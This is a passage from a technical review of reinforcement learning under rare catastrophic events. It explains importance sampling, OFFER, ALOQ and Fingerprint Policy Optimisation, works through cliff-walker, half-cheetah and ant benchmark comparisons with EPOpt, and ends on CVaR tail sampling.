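EPOpt's warm-up changes ε more abruptly than the schedule does, dropping it from 1 to its target in a single step. The policy gets no updates at intermediate values, where successes and bad outcomes would both count. In the maze, 100 unfiltered iterations would probably produce a policy that takes the short route. With a guard in 20% of episodes, the worst tenth would then consist mostly of low-return trips along the short route, with no examples of the long one. Greenberg and colleagues report that starting the plain CVaR gradient from an ordinary trained policy doesn't solve the problem, because it only encourages the short route.

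The warm-up was enough for the hopper, probably because a robust way of hopping differs only modestly from an ordinary one. In the maze, the safe policy takes a different route from the start, and small corrections to the short route don't lead to it.

Neither version of the schedule removes unsolvable environments. Starting at ε = 1 lets the policy learn the solvable ones first if they are common enough to dominate the average. In Lava World they were too rare because most goals were in the lava, and domain randomisation also taught the agent to jump straight in. Even when the early phase goes well, the unsolvable environments fill the worst fraction again once ε reaches a small target value.

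## Methods that choose the environment parameters directly

EPOpt's filter cannot make a rare event appear more often in its batches. An engineer who controls the simulator can make the event happen in half of all training episodes, and several methods do this. Unlike EPOpt, these methods are risk-neutral, meaning they look for the policy with the highest average return when every event has its true probability.

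### Oversampling an event and correcting for it

Learning about rare events by random sampling takes many episodes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how many are needed to estimate an event's probability. For a typical error of a tenth of that probability, the formula gives about 9,900 episodes for a 1% event and about 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event.

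*Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution and correcting the result. Let P(p) be the true distribution of the environment parameters and Q(p) the distribution that the simulator samples from. Multiplying each return by the weight P(p)/Q(p) leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\bigl[\eta(\theta,p)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Bigl[\frac{P(p)}{Q(p)}\,\eta(\theta,p)\Bigr].$$

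An environment sampled fifty times as often as it should be gets a fiftieth of the weight. This correction works for any sampling distribution Q that gives nonzero probability to every environment that affects the average.

In the earlier driving example, fast driving has a true average return of 970. Suppose the simulator now produces the crash conditions half the time.

| Outcome | Return | True probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Weighted return |
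|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 5,940 |
| Crash | −200,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −4,000 |

The weighted returns average 970, which is the correct value. A batch of ten averages exactly 970 with five crashes, 1,964 with four and −24 with six. Slow driving always returns 2,500, and about 83% of batches of ten sampled this way correctly rank fast driving below it, compared with fewer than 10% under natural sampling. A policy gradient can use the same weights by multiplying each trajectory's term in the sum by its weight.

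Oversampling crashes reduces the variance only up to a point. If the simulator produces a crash in 50% of episodes, the standard deviation of a single weighted return is about 5,000, compared with 20,200 under natural sampling. At 99%, the few normal episodes would each get a weight of 99, and the standard deviation would rise to 29,800, which is worse than not oversampling at all.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) adjusts the probability of sampling the rare event during learning. The probability starts at one half and moves towards the event's share of the average return, calculated using absolute values. In the driving example, crashes contribute 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 and normal episodes contribute 0.99 × 3,000 = 2,970, so the probability of sampling a crash would settle at about 40%.

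They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years and undelivered traffic incurred large penalties. The method raised the daily chance of a failure somewhere in the network from under 1% to 15.5%. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary sampling fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

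The engineer must know which event matters, be able to trigger it in the simulator, and know its true probability. The event must also occur independently of what the policy does. The method only evaluates a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) extends the idea to a policy that is still learning, to prepare computing networks for server failures.

### OFFER: learning what to oversample

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removed the need to identify the event in advance. Its method, off-environment reinforcement learning, makes two updates after each trajectory. The first is a policy gradient step with importance weights, and the second changes the sampling distribution in the direction that reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. A rare event with a huge penalty causes much of that variance, so the second update tends to make the method sample the event more often.

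One test of OFFER used a version of the mountain car task in which one episode in a hundred shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. These rare episodes contributed roughly ten times as much to the average penalty as the normal ones. An ordinary policy gradient improved only on the normal episodes, so its overall average barely changed. OFFER learned to sample the rare event about 80% of the time when the policy could observe which landscape it was on, and about 90% when it could not. In both cases it did much better overall, but it improved more slowly on normal episodes early in training.

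Ciosek and Whiteson proved that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy under standard conditions. The proof holds for any sampling distribution that is nonzero everywhere, so a poor choice slows learning without changing where it converges. In practice, the slowdown can be severe. De Asis, Graves and Sutton (2023) note in *Value-aware Importance Weighting for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that importance weights tend to have extreme variance, which often makes learning unstable.

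The problem is worst when the altered probabilities apply at every time step. The weight of a trajectory is then a product with one factor per step, and the tutorial and review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the variance of such products grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a gust of wind has a 1% chance of hitting a robot at each step, and the simulator raises this to 2%. Over 1,000 steps, an episode with 20 gusts, the expected number in the simulator, gets a weight of 0.02. An episode with 10 gusts gets a weight of 22.6, so it counts more than 1,100 times as much.

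OFFER's formula also requires the probability of each observed transition under both the true and the altered physics, but most simulators produce the next state without reporting its probability. These probabilities aren't needed if the simulator draws the environment parameters once per episode and records them. Given the same parameters, the transition probabilities are identical under both distributions, so they cancel and only P(p)/Q(p) remains, as in the driving example.

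### ALOQ: choosing every trial

When each simulation is slow, it is worth using computation to choose which one to run. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) presents a method, ALOQ, that selects both the policy and the environment for every trial and needs no importance weights.

ALOQ relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value of a function at untested points and gives an error bar for each prediction. The error bars are narrow near tested points and widen further away. In ALOQ, the inputs are the policy's parameters together with the environment's, and the output is the return. One iteration has six steps:

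1. Fit the Gaussian process to all trials so far.
2. For each candidate policy, average the predicted returns over the true distribution of environments. This gives an estimate μ of the policy's average return and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Choose the policy with the highest μ + κσ, where the constant κ sets how much to favour policies whose averages are still uncertain.
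4. For that policy, choose the environment whose simulation would reduce σ the most.
5. Simulate that policy in that environment.
6. Find the tested policy with the best predicted average, choose an environment for it by the same rule, and simulate that pair too.

Step 3 is *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a model's predictions and uncertainties to decide where to search for a maximum. Steps 2 and 4 are *Bayesian quadrature*, which uses a model of a function to estimate its integral, here an average over environments. The averaging in step 2 takes no simulation because it uses the model's predictions. Step 4 can also be worked out in advance, because the error bars depend on where the trials were, not on their results. Step 6 guards against recommending a policy that looks good only because the model's estimate is rough.

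Rare events are hard to model with a standard Gaussian process, which assumes that the function varies at about the same rate everywhere, because returns change abruptly where collisions begin. ALOQ therefore learns from the data how to stretch and compress each input axis so that a narrow region of sharp change takes up more of the axis.

#### Two robot-arm tasks

Paul and colleagues tested ALOQ on a simulated arm whose three joint angles determine how close its tip gets to a target. The cost was 100 times the remaining distance. In the first task, the arm might be near a wall because the robot had misjudged its position, and hitting the wall carried a penalty of 2,500. In the second, a range of angles for the first joint carried a 5% risk of breaking it, with a penalty of 2,000 if it broke. The table gives the median expected cost of the final policy over 20 runs, and lower is better.

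| Method | Wall | Joint breakage |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with randomly drawn environments | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| ALOQ without stretching the axes | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| ALOQ without the second trial (step 6) | 74.1 | 17.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation that ignores the environment | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| REINFORCE | 32.3 | 94.5 |
| TRPO | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation had a result of 100.6. A 5% chance of a penalty of 2,000 adds 100 to the average, so it probably placed the arm almost exactly on the target but left it at risk of breaking. REINFORCE and TRPO solved both tasks when the simulator contained no wall or breakage. With the rare events present, they settled on poor policies and did not recover, even after 10,000 simulated trials, whereas ALOQ's results came from fewer than 200.

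Actively choosing the environments roughly halved the median cost compared with drawing them at random. But in a quarter of ALOQ's runs on the wall task, the cost was 22.3 or more, worse than the median for two of its reduced versions.

#### A walking robot with damaged legs

The second test used a six-legged robot that had to cross a finish line within five seconds. Each of the front two and back two legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which gives 81 possible bodies. The controller had 36 parameters, too many for ALOQ to search, so the researchers restricted the search to an existing archive that describes each controller by six numbers, which give the share of time each foot spends on the ground.

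When the robot was damaged, the policy that ALOQ chose had an expected return of 77.7, compared with 65.5 for the best policy for an intact robot. The chance that all four legs are intact is 0.85⁴, or 52%, so damage is common even though most of the individual damaged bodies are rare. The experiment therefore tests robustness to varied bodies more than the handling of a rare catastrophe.

The policy also beat the intact-robot policy on a physical robot, in a test where only the rear legs could be damaged. But both policies did worse than in simulation. With either policy, an undamaged robot travelled more than a metre in the simulator but at most 0.75 metres in reality. These results come from an extended version of the work, *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2020), which adds a method for deciding whether to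 run each trial in the simulator or on the physical robot. The method compares how much each option would reduce the uncertainty about real performance.

With a budget of 200 trials, the extended method trained a physical arm to hit a hanging ball at a target speed. In three runs, it found policies with expected returns of 28, 89 and 94 after 13, 34 and 48 physical trials, respectively. Policies that ALOQ learned from 200 simulated trials alone had a median return of 4 on the same arm.

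#### Why ALOQ cannot train a neural network

Bayesian optimisation has rarely succeeded with more than about twenty inputs, because the number of trials needed to cover the space grows too fast. A neural network policy has thousands of weights. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of trials, so fitting one to the 48,000 trajectories used in EPOpt's hopper runs would take about 14 million times as much computation as fitting one to 200. The 2020 article adds that existing convergence guarantees do not cover ALOQ, because it adjusts the model after every trial and actively chooses its environments.

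### Fingerprint policy optimisation

Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO), from the 2018 paper in which Paul and colleagues warned about significant rare events, still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose the training environments. A policy gradient method trains the neural network.

The engineer first picks a family of sampling distributions Q with a few adjustable settings, written ψ. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, ψ can simply be the probability of the event during training. FPO then looks for the ψ that will produce the best policy after one more update:

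$$\psi_n=\arg\max_{\psi}\;J\bigl(\mathrm{TRPO}(\psi,\pi_n)\bigr),\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\bigl[R(\pi,p)\bigr].$$

Here πₙ is the current policy, R(π, p) is the return of policy π in environment p, and TRPO(ψ, πₙ) is the policy after a TRPO step on trajectories from environments drawn from Q with settings ψ. J measures the updated policy's performance under the true distribution P rather than under Q.

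One iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw environment parameters from Q with the current ψ and run the current policy once with each draw.
2. Take one TRPO step on all of these trajectories.
3. Run the new policy in a separate set of environments to estimate its true average return J.
4. Add one data point to the Gaussian process. The inputs are ψ and a short description of the policy before the step, and the output is J after it.
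5. Use the Gaussian process to choose the next ψ.

In the driving example, suppose the policy drives fast and ψ is the share of training episodes with crash conditions. If ψ is 0.01, a batch of ten usually contains no crash, so the TRPO step favours speed and the true average stays low. If ψ is 0.5, the batch contains several crashes, the step slows the car, and the average rises. After enough iterations with low and high ψ, the Gaussian process predicts that a fast policy improves more when ψ is high.

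#### Measuring the true average

Step 3 must be accurate even when the event is rare, or the Gaussian process will learn from misleading results. Sampling environments at random from P would take far too many trajectories. If there are only a few possible environments, FPO runs the policy in each one, weights each return by that environment's true probability, and adds up the results. For fast driving, two episodes are enough, one with crash conditions and one without. When randomness within an episode also affects the return, FPO can run several episodes per environment.

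For continuous parameters, FPO uses *numerical quadrature*, which estimates an integral from the function's values at selected points. Its rule, adaptive Gauss–Kronrod quadrature, adds points where the estimate looks inaccurate, but it could still miss a catastrophe confined to a region narrower than the spacing between points.

Reweighting the training trajectories from step 1 would avoid these extra simulations, but Paul and colleagues reject this option. They argue that the weights depend on unknown transition probabilities, though this objection does not apply if the simulator records the parameters it drew at the start of each episode. Their stronger reason is that FPO chooses ψ to help the policy learn, and a distribution that is good for learning may be poor for estimating the average.

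#### Describing a policy in a few numbers

The best ψ depends on the policy. A robot learns little from crash conditions while it barely moves, but needs them once it has learned to drive fast. The Gaussian process therefore needs some description of the policy, but it cannot handle thousands of network weights. Earlier work on multi-agent reinforcement learning had used only the training iteration number for a similar purpose. In FPO, that was not enough, and the Gaussian process treated all differences in J as noise.

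Paul and colleagues add one of two *fingerprints* to the iteration number. The *state fingerprint* is a bell curve fitted to the states the policy visits, with a separate spread for each component of the state. The *action fingerprint* is a bell curve fitted to the actions it takes. The hopper has eleven state numbers and three torques, so a mean and a spread for each would give 22 numbers for the state fingerprint and 6 for the action fingerprint, regardless of the network's size.

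The Gaussian process computes the similarity of two past updates by multiplying three terms, one each for ψ, the iteration number and the fingerprint. An old result therefore influences a prediction only if it is close on all three. The fingerprint term uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so comparing even long fingerprints gives a single distance.

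A bell curve is a crude summary because it leaves out timing, so two policies that apply the same torques at different moments can have the same action fingerprint and behave quite differently. But the fingerprint only has to separate policies that need different training environments. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of fingerprint worked about equally well, so an engineer can use whichever is shorter.

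#### Two rules for choosing the next distribution

The Gaussian process predicts the next policy's average return for each ψ and the uncertainty of that prediction. The simpler rule for choosing ψ is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB), the same formula that ALOQ uses to choose policies. FPO sets κ to 2. Suppose the model predicts 2,400 for ψ = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 50, and 2,300 for ψ = 0.2 with a standard deviation of 150. The upper bounds are 2,500 and 2,600, so FPO tries ψ = 0.2, which has a lower predicted return but could exceed it by more.

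The other rule, *fast information-theoretic Bayesian optimisation* (FITBO), chooses the ψ whose result should reveal the most about the best achievable value. Its developers designed it for searches in which only the final recommendation matters, but FPO takes a policy training step with every ψ it chooses. On a half-cheetah task with a rare bonus, FPO with the state fingerprint had a median return over ten runs of 5,464 with UCB and 3,187 with FITBO. Paul and colleagues suspect that FITBO explores too much. On their other two tasks, the rules performed about equally well.

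#### Accepting a biased gradient

FPO does not weight its training trajectories by P/Q, so each TRPO step follows the gradient of the average return under Q instead of P. If Q makes crashes fifty times too common, they count fifty times too much in the gradient. Importance weights would remove this bias, but they could make the gradient much noisier. FPO relies on the Gaussian process to balance bias against noise, using only feedback on whether the step improved the average return under P.

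The measurement in step 3 reveals the bias. In the earlier variant, where a crash episode returns only −2,000, fast driving is the better policy, with a true average of 2,950. When half of all training episodes contain crashes, its average in training is only 500, so the gradient wrongly favours slowing down. The new policy's true average then falls towards 2,500, the return of slow driving. With this lower value in its data, the Gaussian process predicts poor results for similar values of ψ, so FPO chooses a lower ψ.

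FPO also differs from OFFER in this respect. OFFER chooses its sampling distribution to reduce the variance of the gradient, but a low-variance gradient estimate does not necessarily lead to the largest improvement. FPO chooses its distribution to maximize the improvement from the next update, so it may pass over one that would lead to a larger improvement after several updates. The FPO paper lists a multi-step version as future work.

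If FPO can run every environment to measure the average, it could also compute the gradient by weighting each environment's gradient by its true probability. This would remove the bias without randomly sampling environments. Paul and colleagues tried this on tasks with discrete environments, but it learned worse policies than FPO.

### Settable parameters, known probabilities

These methods work only on causes of failure that the engineer can set in the simulator. If a robot falls because of chance events during an episode, and no setting controls those events, there are no parameter values to oversample. EPOpt's filter keeps any trajectory with a low return, whatever caused it.

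FPO is also more sensitive than EPOpt to the number of environment parameters. It can train a network of any size, but its quadrature needs many more trajectories with each environment parameter added. With ten points per parameter, the four parameters of the original hopper experiment would require 10,000 trajectories to measure one policy, about 40 times EPOpt's whole batch. EPOpt draws random samples, and their number does not have to grow with the number of parameters.

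The most demanding assumption is that the true distribution is known. In the driving example, slow driving has the better average only if the chance of a crash is above about 0.25%. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, fast driving would average 2,797, compared with 2,500 for slow driving. Data on rare events are scarce, so an engineer may well not know which figure is right. Oversampling the crash teaches the policy how to respond to it, but how much speed to give up still depends on the true probability of a crash.

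ALOQ can work with an estimated distribution. In another robot-arm test, engineers had to infer the friction in the joints from a few trials. Paul and colleagues compared a policy that ALOQ trained over the whole range of plausible friction values with one optimised for the single most likely value. ALOQ's policy had an average cost of 19.8, against 28.8 for the other, and 0.2% of its episodes had very high costs, against 4.2%. However, the test drew its friction values from the same estimated distribution, so it did not measure what happens when the estimate is wrong.

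CVaR helps here because it protects against errors in the assumed distribution. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR of fast driving is −17,300 if the chance of a crash is 1%, and 970 if it is 0.1%. The CVaR of slow driving is 2,500 in both cases, so a risk-averse engineer would choose it without knowing which probability is correct. If the true probability is 0.1%, choosing slow driving lowers the average return by 297 per episode.

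## Head-to-head tests with rare large penalties and bonuses

Paul and colleagues compared FPO with EPOpt on three simulated tasks with significant rare events, two of them penalties and one a bonus.

| Task | Rare event | True probability | Episodes EPOpt learns from | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walker | A fall that costs 5,000 | Depends on how far the agent walks | Lowest 20% (ε = 0.2) | 10,000 |
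| Half-cheetah | Large bonus, with a target speed of 4 | 2% | Highest 20% (ε = 0.8, filter reversed) | 12,500 |
| Ant | Costly damage at speeds above 2 | 5% | Not stated | 12,500 |

The batch sizes count time steps because the experiments used the rllab code library. According to rllab's *Implementing New Algorithms (Advanced)*, the library collects roughly a set number of time steps per update and lets the last episode finish. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), which introduced rllab, ran its walking and running tasks for up to 500 steps per episode. The estimates below assume that the FPO experiments kept that limit, so a batch held about 20 full-length episodes on the cliff and 25 on the other two tasks. Unless noted otherwise, they also assume that EPOpt simulated one batch of the listed size and then filtered it, which the FPO paper leaves unclear.

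The next table gives the average return of the final policies when every event has its true probability. Each cell shows the median of ten training runs from different random starts, followed by the lower and upper quartiles. All five methods updated their policies with TRPO. The FPO row is for the version with the UCB rule and the state fingerprint.

| Method | Cliff walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
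|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 441.5 (427 to 450) | 5,464 (3,914 to 5,906) | 674 (491 to 713) |
| Random choice | 358.9 (346 to 373) | 2,133 (1,722 to 2,646) | 576 (460 to 640) |
| Enumeration | – | 2,796 (2,443 to 3,428) | 273 (256 to 286) |
| EPOpt | 282.1 (−44 to 354) | 4,066 (804 to 4,421) | −1,607 (−1,732 to −1,455) |
| Plain TRPO | −135.5 (−1,479 to 243) | 1,071 (1,060 to 1,086) | −1,669 (−1,747 to −1,585) |

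Random choice and enumeration are controls. Random choice picks a new sampling distribution for every update without a model to guide it. Enumeration weights each environment's gradient by its true probability, so it can't be used for the cliff, whose position varies continuously.

### Cliff walker

The agent moves along a line. It starts near 0, and each step takes it about 0.025 to the left or right, with a small random error. Its reward at each step equals its position, so it does best by walking to the right and staying there. Somewhere beyond 1 is a cliff that it cannot see, and a fall costs 5,000 and ends the episode. (An early draft of the paper gives the cost as 50,000.)

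The cliff's position changes from episode to episode. It is never nearer than 1, and it lies nearer than 1 + x in a fraction x² of episodes. An agent that stops at 1.2 therefore falls in 4% of episodes. The table gives the value of different stopping points over 500 steps, ignoring the random error.

| Stops at | Chance of a fall | Return without a fall | Average return | CVaR at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
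| 1.00 | 0% | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 1.04 | 0.16% | 498 | 490 | 455 |
| 1.20 | 4% | 571 | 349 | −538 |
| 1.40 | 16% | 661 | −240 | −3,842 |

The average return is highest when the agent stops at about 1.04, just past the nearest possible cliff. But only about 3% of 20-episode batches from an agent that stops there contain a fall. In the rest, episodes where the agent went further earned more, so the update moves the stopping point further out.

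At 1.2, a batch of 20 contains 0.8 falls on average, and 44% of batches still contain none. EPOpt keeps only the four lowest returns, which raises the average share of falls from 4% of the batch to 20% of the returns it keeps. This is the p/ε effect described earlier, and it is consistent with EPOpt's median of 282, which is far better than plain TRPO's −135.5. In batches without a fall, though, the four lowest returns come from the agents that stayed furthest back, and comparing them with one another still favours walking towards the edge.

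Plain TRPO has a worse median return than an agent that never moves, which would score about zero. A policy that walks to about 1.37 and falls in 14% of episodes would score about the same as TRPO's median. At that rate, about 95% of batches would contain a fall, so a lack of falls to learn from can't be the whole problem. Paul and colleagues also blame noisy gradients, and one of their side tests supports this. When they removed the 5,000 penalty, so that a fall only ended the episode, plain TRPO became far more stable and learned a good policy, though FPO still did somewhat better.

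EPOpt trained without its filter for the first 150 iterations, so its filtered updates may have started from a policy that already walked too far. EPOpt's upper quartile of 354 is below the median for random choice and well below FPO's lower quartile of 427, so a few unlucky runs do not explain the gap.

The cliff also exposed weaknesses in the other methods. FPO's lower quartile dropped to 335 when it used the action fingerprint instead of the state fingerprint. The simulator uses only the sign of the agent's action, so a bell curve fitted to the actions describes the behaviour poorly. ALOQ reached a median of only 57, probably because even this small network has 47 weights, too many for ALOQ to search well.

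### Half-cheetah, with the filter reversed

In 98% of half-cheetah episodes, the robot's target speed is 2, and its reward drops in proportion to how far its speed is from the target. In the other 2%, the target is 4 and there is a large bonus. The robot can't detect which kind of episode it is in, so it needs one way of running that does well on average over both.

Plain TRPO learned to run at a speed of about 2 and ignored the bonus. OFFER did no better, with a median of 1,097. FPO's policies ran at a range of speeds between 2 and 4, giving up some reward in ordinary episodes to collect more in the rare ones.

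EPOpt's normal filter would have been useless here because it discards high-return episodes, including those with the bonus. Paul and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the 80th percentile and trained on the episodes above it. This version maximises the average of the best fifth of outcomes, a risk-seeking objective that is the opposite of EPOpt's usual one, so the result provides little evidence about the algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues designed.

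The reversed filter's median of 4,066 beat both controls and FPO with the state fingerprint and the FITBO rule. But EPOpt was unreliable, as its lower quartile of 804 is below the return of plain TRPO. The paper's appendix calls enumeration the next best baseline after FPO, although EPOpt's median in the same appendix is higher than enumeration's.

### Where the five-times figure comes from

The FPO paper reports that EPOpt improved after iteration 4,000 on the half-cheetah but needed about five times as many samples as FPO. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, which could have been derived in at least two ways.

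Discarding four episodes in five could be the whole explanation, since filling a training batch of 12,500 time steps would then take about 62,500 steps of simulation. The ratio of simulated steps to training steps would be five at every iteration, regardless of how well the policy was learning.

The figure could instead mean that EPOpt needed five times as much simulation to reach a certain return. The ratio would then depend on the return used, which can't be FPO's final median because EPOpt's median finished about 1,400 points lower.

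The two readings also imply different tests of EPOpt. If EPOpt simulated 62,500 steps per update, each batch held about 125 episodes, and only 8% of its batches would have contained no bonus episode, compared with 60% for the methods with 25 episodes per batch. Some of EPOpt's lead over plain TRPO could then come from the larger batches rather than the filter. If EPOpt instead simulated 12,500 steps, the filter left TRPO only about 2,500 to learn from. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that TRPO generally needs large batches. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, 25,000 steps gave the best results, and small batches made training less stable.

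The comparison may also have left out FPO's evaluation episodes, because the paper doesn't state whether its sample counts include them. The half-cheetah task has only two environments, so evaluation takes at least two episodes per update, or 1,000 time steps, which would add 8% to each batch and reduce the ratio from 5 to about 4.6. Ten episodes per environment would add 80% and reduce the ratio to about 2.8.

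The cliff requires more evaluation because its position is continuous. Common Gauss–Kronrod rules start with 15 or 21 points. At one 500-step episode per point, that is 7,500 to 10,500 steps, about as many as in the training batch. The adaptive version can add more.

The five-times figure is therefore weak evidence of how many samples EPOpt generally needs. It comes from a reversed filter on one task with a rare bonus, and it may just be the reciprocal of the fraction of trajectories kept.

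### Ant

The ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. Its state has 111 numbers, compared with 17 for the half-cheetah. It gains reward by moving fast, but speeds above 2 carry a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large negative reward and ends the episode. The average returns of plain TRPO and EPOpt both fell sharply after about 1,000 iterations, as their policies began to exceed that speed. Paul and colleagues explain that damage occurs too rarely in training for either method to learn that the risk outweighs the reward for running faster.

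Whether this explanation is right depends on what the 5% refers to. The task description doesn't specify, but the paper's formal set-up draws the environment parameters once, at the start of each episode, so the 5% probably means that a fast ant gets damaged in 5% of episodes. If the 5% chance applied at every time step, damage would be very common, because plain TRPO's final policies exceeded speed 2 about half the time and an ant would last only about 20 fast steps on average.

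Once the policy runs fast, each episode has a 5% chance of damage, so a batch of 25 episodes contains 1.25 damaged ants on average, and 72% of batches contain at least one. Over 1,000 updates, that makes about 1,250 damaged ants. Plain TRPO therefore trained on plenty of examples of damage, but they were spread thinly over many small batches.

Noise is a better explanation, and the paper's introduction gives it for a similar example. If a fast ant otherwise earns a positive return, an average of −1,669 implies that damage reduces the return by more than 33,000. One more damaged ant in a batch of 25 would therefore lower the batch average by over 1,300, about twice FPO's final return. The damaged ant may have moved just like the undamaged ones, because the only difference was a hidden parameter. A baseline that uses only the ant's state cannot predict which fast run will end in damage.

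EPOpt finished only 63 points above plain TRPO here, although its filter should have helped at least as much as it did on the cliff. With ε = 0.2, damaged ants would make up about 25% of the kept episodes, and with ε = 0.1 about 50%. It is hard to tell why the gain was so small without knowing the value of ε or the iteration at which filtering began.

Blindness to success may have contributed, because the worst episodes would include ants that were damaged, fell over or barely moved, but rarely one that ran well just below the limit. The small batches left after filtering would also add noise. The paper does not test either explanation directly.

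### Frequent exposure and adaptive choice

FPO makes rare events common in training and adjusts their frequency as the policy changes. The controls help separate these two effects. The next table shows how much of FPO's improvement over plain TRPO each other method achieved, based on the medians above.

| Method | Cliff walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 86% | 24% | 96% |
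| Enumeration | – | 39% | 83% |
| EPOpt | 72% | 68% | 3% |

On the ant, random choice was nearly as good as FPO. It drew the probability of damage for each update uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives an average of 0.5, and the probabilities that FPO chose were also close to 0.5. The final policies ran at almost the same range of speeds as FPO's. Their median return was 576, compared with 519 for FPO with the UCB rule and the action fingerprint.

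Paul and colleagues also trained with fixed damage rates, and those from 0.3 to 0.7 reached the same final level as FPO, so FPO's adaptive choice of rate mainly sped up learning. At a rate of 0.3, a batch of 25 fast episodes contains 7.5 damaged ants on average, and only about one batch in 7,500 contains none. An engineer with this task could set the damage rate to 0.5 and train with ordinary TRPO, without a Gaussian process or any evaluation episodes.

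A rough setting works because exaggerating the damage doesn't change which policy is best. Staying below speed 2 is right whether damage strikes 5% or 50% of fast episodes. The half-cheetah's two target speeds conflict, so the best compromise depends on how often each target appears. A random schedule changes that compromise from one update to the next. Random choice got only a quarter of FPO's improvement on this task, even though it made the bonus common, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the probability well.

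The enumeration results are harder to explain. Enumeration did worse than random choice on the ant, even though it avoids both the sampling problem and the bias.

For the half-cheetah, one possible reason is that a robot running at a speed of 2 loses reward in 98% of cases if it speeds up slightly. The correct gradient may therefore keep it at that speed, while an exaggerated bonus would push it past the dip in average return. That reasoning doesn't apply to the ant, where the correct gradient should lead away from damage. Enumeration did learn to avoid most of the damage, but its returns stayed low and varied little between runs.

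### Scoring a risk-averse method by its average return

The FPO paper acknowledges that EPOpt and FPO have different objectives. EPOpt normally maximises CVaR, but the tests score every method by its average return. In their own experiments, Rajeswaran and colleagues used the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case. The FPO paper has no comparable measure, since its quartiles describe differences between training runs, not between a policy's good and bad episodes.

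This mismatch matters less than it might seem on the two penalty tasks. In the cliff calculation, the policy with the best CVaR at ε = 0.2 stops at about 1.01 and has an average return of 484, within about 6 points of the best possible. An agent that had learned to maximise CVaR would therefore have scored very well on this test, but EPOpt finished 159 points behind FPO.

EPOpt also failed on the ant when judged by CVaR, the measure it optimizes. The median run's average return was −1,607, and CVaR can never be higher than the average, so that run's CVaR was −1,607 or lower for any ε. An ant that always moved slowly would never suffer damage and would do better on both measures. Scoring by the average would put EPOpt at a disadvantage in a task like the Guarded Maze, where the route with the best average differs from the one with the best CVaR.

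A risk-averse rule can also do poorly on average because it makes a good solution harder to find. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) gives an example from planning, where a controller compares possible action sequences in several randomised simulators before it acts. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, judging each sequence by its worst simulated outcome generally gave the highest average cost, while judging by the best outcome gave the lowest or close to it. The paper suggests that randomising the physics protects against model errors but also reshapes the landscape the planner searches, and that these effects can conflict. The method doesn't use a policy gradient, so this is only an analogy for EPOpt, but it shows that a poor average score isn't necessarily the result of trading performance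 for caution.

The comparison also comes from FPO's developers, who had more reason to refine their own method than its rivals. They tested four versions of FPO but report EPOpt at only one ε on the cliff and one on the half-cheetah, so readers can't see whether another value would have done better. They used ten random starts and published quartiles, so the differences between runs are easier to judge than in the original EPOpt study. The very large gap on the ant is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could depend on an unsuitable ε or a late start to filtering.

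The experiments did not test EPOpt with damage in half of the episodes. Because FPO differed from EPOpt in both its sampling and its objective, this control would have shown whether EPOpt's filter was the problem or whether EPOpt just needed more examples of damage.

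## Sampling hard environments more often while keeping the CVaR goal

EPOpt selects the worst trajectories only after the simulator has run them all. FPO chooses its environments beforehand, but it maximises the average return. Several later methods combine the two ideas by keeping an objective that stresses bad outcomes and sampling more of the environments that tend to produce them.

### The most that tail sampling could save

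Suppose a simulator produced only trajectories from the worst fraction ε, in their natural proportions. Greenberg and colleagues (2022, Proposition 1) proved that the CVaR gradient estimate would then have at most ε times its usual variance for the same number of simulated trajectories.

The proof uses importance weights. Sampling only from the tail makes each trajectory in it 1/ε times as likely, so each gets a weight of ε. Let H be one trajectory's term in the ordinary estimator, which is zero outside the tail, and let g be the true gradient for one of the policy's weights. Then

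$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{tail}}(\varepsilon H)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}[H^2]-g^2=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[H^2]-g^2\le\varepsilon\bigl(\mathbb{E}[H^2]-g^2\bigr)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(H).$$

The variance depends on the square of the weight, and the change of distribution cancels only one of the two factors of ε. The remaining factor reduces the variance.

This is enough to cancel the extra gradient error caused by filtering. In the earlier bell-curve example, with 240 trajectories, the typical error of the gradient would fall from 31% to 8% at ε = 0.1, and from 96% to 7% at ε = 0.01, compared with 9% for the gradient of the plain average.

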